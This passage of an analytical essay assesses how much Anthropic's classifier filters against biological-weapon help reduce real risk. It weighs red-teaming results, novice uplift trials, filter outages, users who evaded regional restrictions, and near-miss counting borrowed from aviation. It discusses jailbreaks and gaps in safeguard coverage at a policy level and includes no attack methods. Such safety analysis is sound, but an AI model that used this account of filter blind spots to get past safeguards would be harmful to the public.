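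Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring, the slower and more thorough checks it ran on conversations afterwards, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. In 2025 it had presented this monitoring as a possible way to measure how often people used jailbreaks in practice. Exemptions from the filters had grown. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions, not counting government users with security clearances.

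The February report also gives results from a similar planning trial of Claude Opus 4. People with the unguarded model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, although every participant's plan contained critical errors. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for the more capable Opus 4.6, because it reserves these expensive trials for models that might not need the strongest protections. That makes sense for deciding which models to protect, but nobody measured how much help the filters blocked on Opus 4.6.

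The filters became cheaper to run. An earlier version added 23% to the cost of running the model, which gives a developer a reason not to use it everywhere. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) screens every conversation with a probe and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. That check combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The full system costs about a fortieth as much as running a large classifier on everything, and it would refuse about 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a single strategy that made the system answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

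By the rule of three, finding none in 1,700 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to one discovery per 570 hours of similar effort. A service with millions of users could face that many hours of attempts in a day, though few of those users would be as skilled as the red team.

### How much help is there to take away?

A filter can't prevent more harm than the model would have added. If people succeed 1.5 times as often with AI as without it, a perfect filter prevents at most a third of their successes:

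largest share a filter can prevent = 1 − 1 ÷ (success rate with AI ÷ success rate without it)

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly how much AI help a classifier could remove.

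Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

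The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who worked without AI. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

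| | Success with AI, relative to without | Most that a perfect filter could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 30% (0% to 62%) |
| Computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) | 76% (62% to 85%) |

These ceilings assume that nobody switches to another model. They also apply to success on individual tasks, while a real attack would require many tasks in a row. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be nearly six times as likely to succeed, and the ceiling would rise from 30% to 83%. The laboratory trial found no such increase in completed sequences, but only nine people finished, so it could easily have missed one.

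Almost 90% of the participants in the computer-based study said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. This doesn't prove that the safeguards failed, because a filter against weapons should let many of the test questions through.

Other laboratory trials have been very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. One, by Anthropic, had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten, and its results favored AI, but it was too small to be conclusive.

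The main dispute is about why AI helped so little in the laboratory. One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing experiments. If that is the main barrier, better models may not help them much more, and filters have little harm to prevent. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse instead requires only basic laboratory skills.

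Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence that bad advice was also to blame. They reread the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method. The 12 people who finished the task were 21% of the original 56, which suggests that the practical work was the obstacle, but they were 41% of the 29.

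The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so giving everyone correct advice might not have produced a 41% success rate. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates how much help a filter could now withhold. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months, and warns that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

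### Who is trying?

The number of attempts is the hardest part to estimate. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, and says that to its knowledge no other company has published such evidence. All five involved people who evaded its regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm, and their work could also lead to vaccines or medicines.

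These people were all working scientists, several with state support. None was a novice with a science degree, the main concern of the ASL-3 argument. We therefore can't estimate from these cases how many novices attempt to build a weapon, but the cases show that the 2025 argument left out an important group.

The filters also treated the five cases differently. They blocked requests for help with a grant application to make a virus spread more easily, and limited another virus researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. But they let Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on toxins went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. The filters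 could therefore score very well on a test that used known weapons, but the test would not measure how they handle such projects.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count gives some idea of how common such use is, but it includes only institutions that Anthropic could identify.

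Developers who don't have a count of attempted attacks can ask experts to estimate it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the 2025 laboratory trial and its implications for biological risk. Researchers can check forecasts of a trial's result by running the trial, but nobody can do the same for a forecast of how many people would attempt an attack.

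### How the estimate can go wrong

Multiplying uncertain numbers produces an even more uncertain one. Suppose a developer estimates four parts of the risk, such as the number of attempts and the chance of success, and each estimate could plausibly be three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. If all four err in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81. If the estimate is one attack per 1,000 years, the true rate could then be one every 12 years.

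The parts also depend on one another. Suppose ten people make an attempt and one of them gets past the safeguards. With full access to the model, their average chance of success would be 1%, so multiplying the averages gives 10 × 10% × 1%, or 0.01 expected successes. But the person who gets past the safeguards is likely to be the most capable. If that person's chance is 8.2% and everyone else's is 0.2%, the average is still 1%, but expected successes rise to 0.082, about eight times as high. A publicly posted jailbreak is worse because it can help all ten at once.

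The calculation also assumes that the safeguards are running. In the example safety case, Clymer and colleagues support this assumption by citing the developer's own commitments and noting that no outsider seems likely to have both the ability and the motive to remove the safeguards. This overlooks that the developer might switch them off by mistake, as Anthropic did on the platforms where contractors generated 133 million exchanges.

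Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that a period when its output filters were down and the model answered harmful questions would be somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such outages to be rare. By that standard, the contractors had something worse than a working jailbreak every day for eleven months, rather than one day in ten. By February 2026, the company was already sending identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to check that the filters blocked the same content on each, but these tests did not reveal the contractor platforms.

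Even a small gap in a filter's coverage can greatly increase the remaining risk. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the added risk wherever it runs. If one would-be attacker in ten finds a route without it, the remaining risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, almost three times as much as the developer believes. Improving the filter from 95% to 99% would lower that only to about 11%.

### Learning from near-misses

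Aviation has a partial answer to the rare-event problem. Airliners crash too rarely for a year's crashes to show whether a new safety measure works, so regulators also study precursor events, which can lead to a disaster but usually don't. These include near-collisions, equipment failures and planes entering a runway without permission.

Suppose one precursor in 1,000 ends in disaster and there are 200 precursors a year, so a disaster happens about once every five years. If precursors fall to 140 in the year after a new measure, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Detecting the same proportional drop in disasters would take decades.

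AI developers could count several kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What it helps to estimate | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, and the days until each is fixed | How often someone could get sustained help | People may keep the best ones secret |
| Filter outages and test prompts that get through | Coverage | Developers don't test routes they have forgotten |
| Novices who repeatedly seek help with a weapon | Attempts | Careful people disguise their purpose |
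| Banned users who return to the same project | Whether a ban interrupts the work | They may return under a name nobody recognises |

Anthropic already does some of this. In 2025 it made a forecast about jailbreaks, which are a precursor, and nine months later it could compare the forecast with what happened. When its filters blocked every request related to the virus grant application, it still investigated and discovered a platform serving dozens of researchers, which it would have missed had it stopped at the block.

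The comparison with aviation has limits. Investigators have studied enough crashes to know which precursors are dangerous, but no AI-assisted biological catastrophe has occurred, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often a jailbreak or an outage leads to one. That rate could also change. If precursors fall from 200 to 140 but a more capable model makes each one twice as likely to end in disaster, the risk rises by 40%. Precursor counts are therefore better for checking parts of the argument, such as coverage and repair time, than for calculating how many attacks were prevented.

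Pilots also usually want others to know about a near-miss, whereas an attacker hides one and a developer may fear bad publicity. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, so that they don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. A similar body could pool reports from AI developers, since one company may see only two or three serious jailbreaks or outages a year, which is too few to show a trend.
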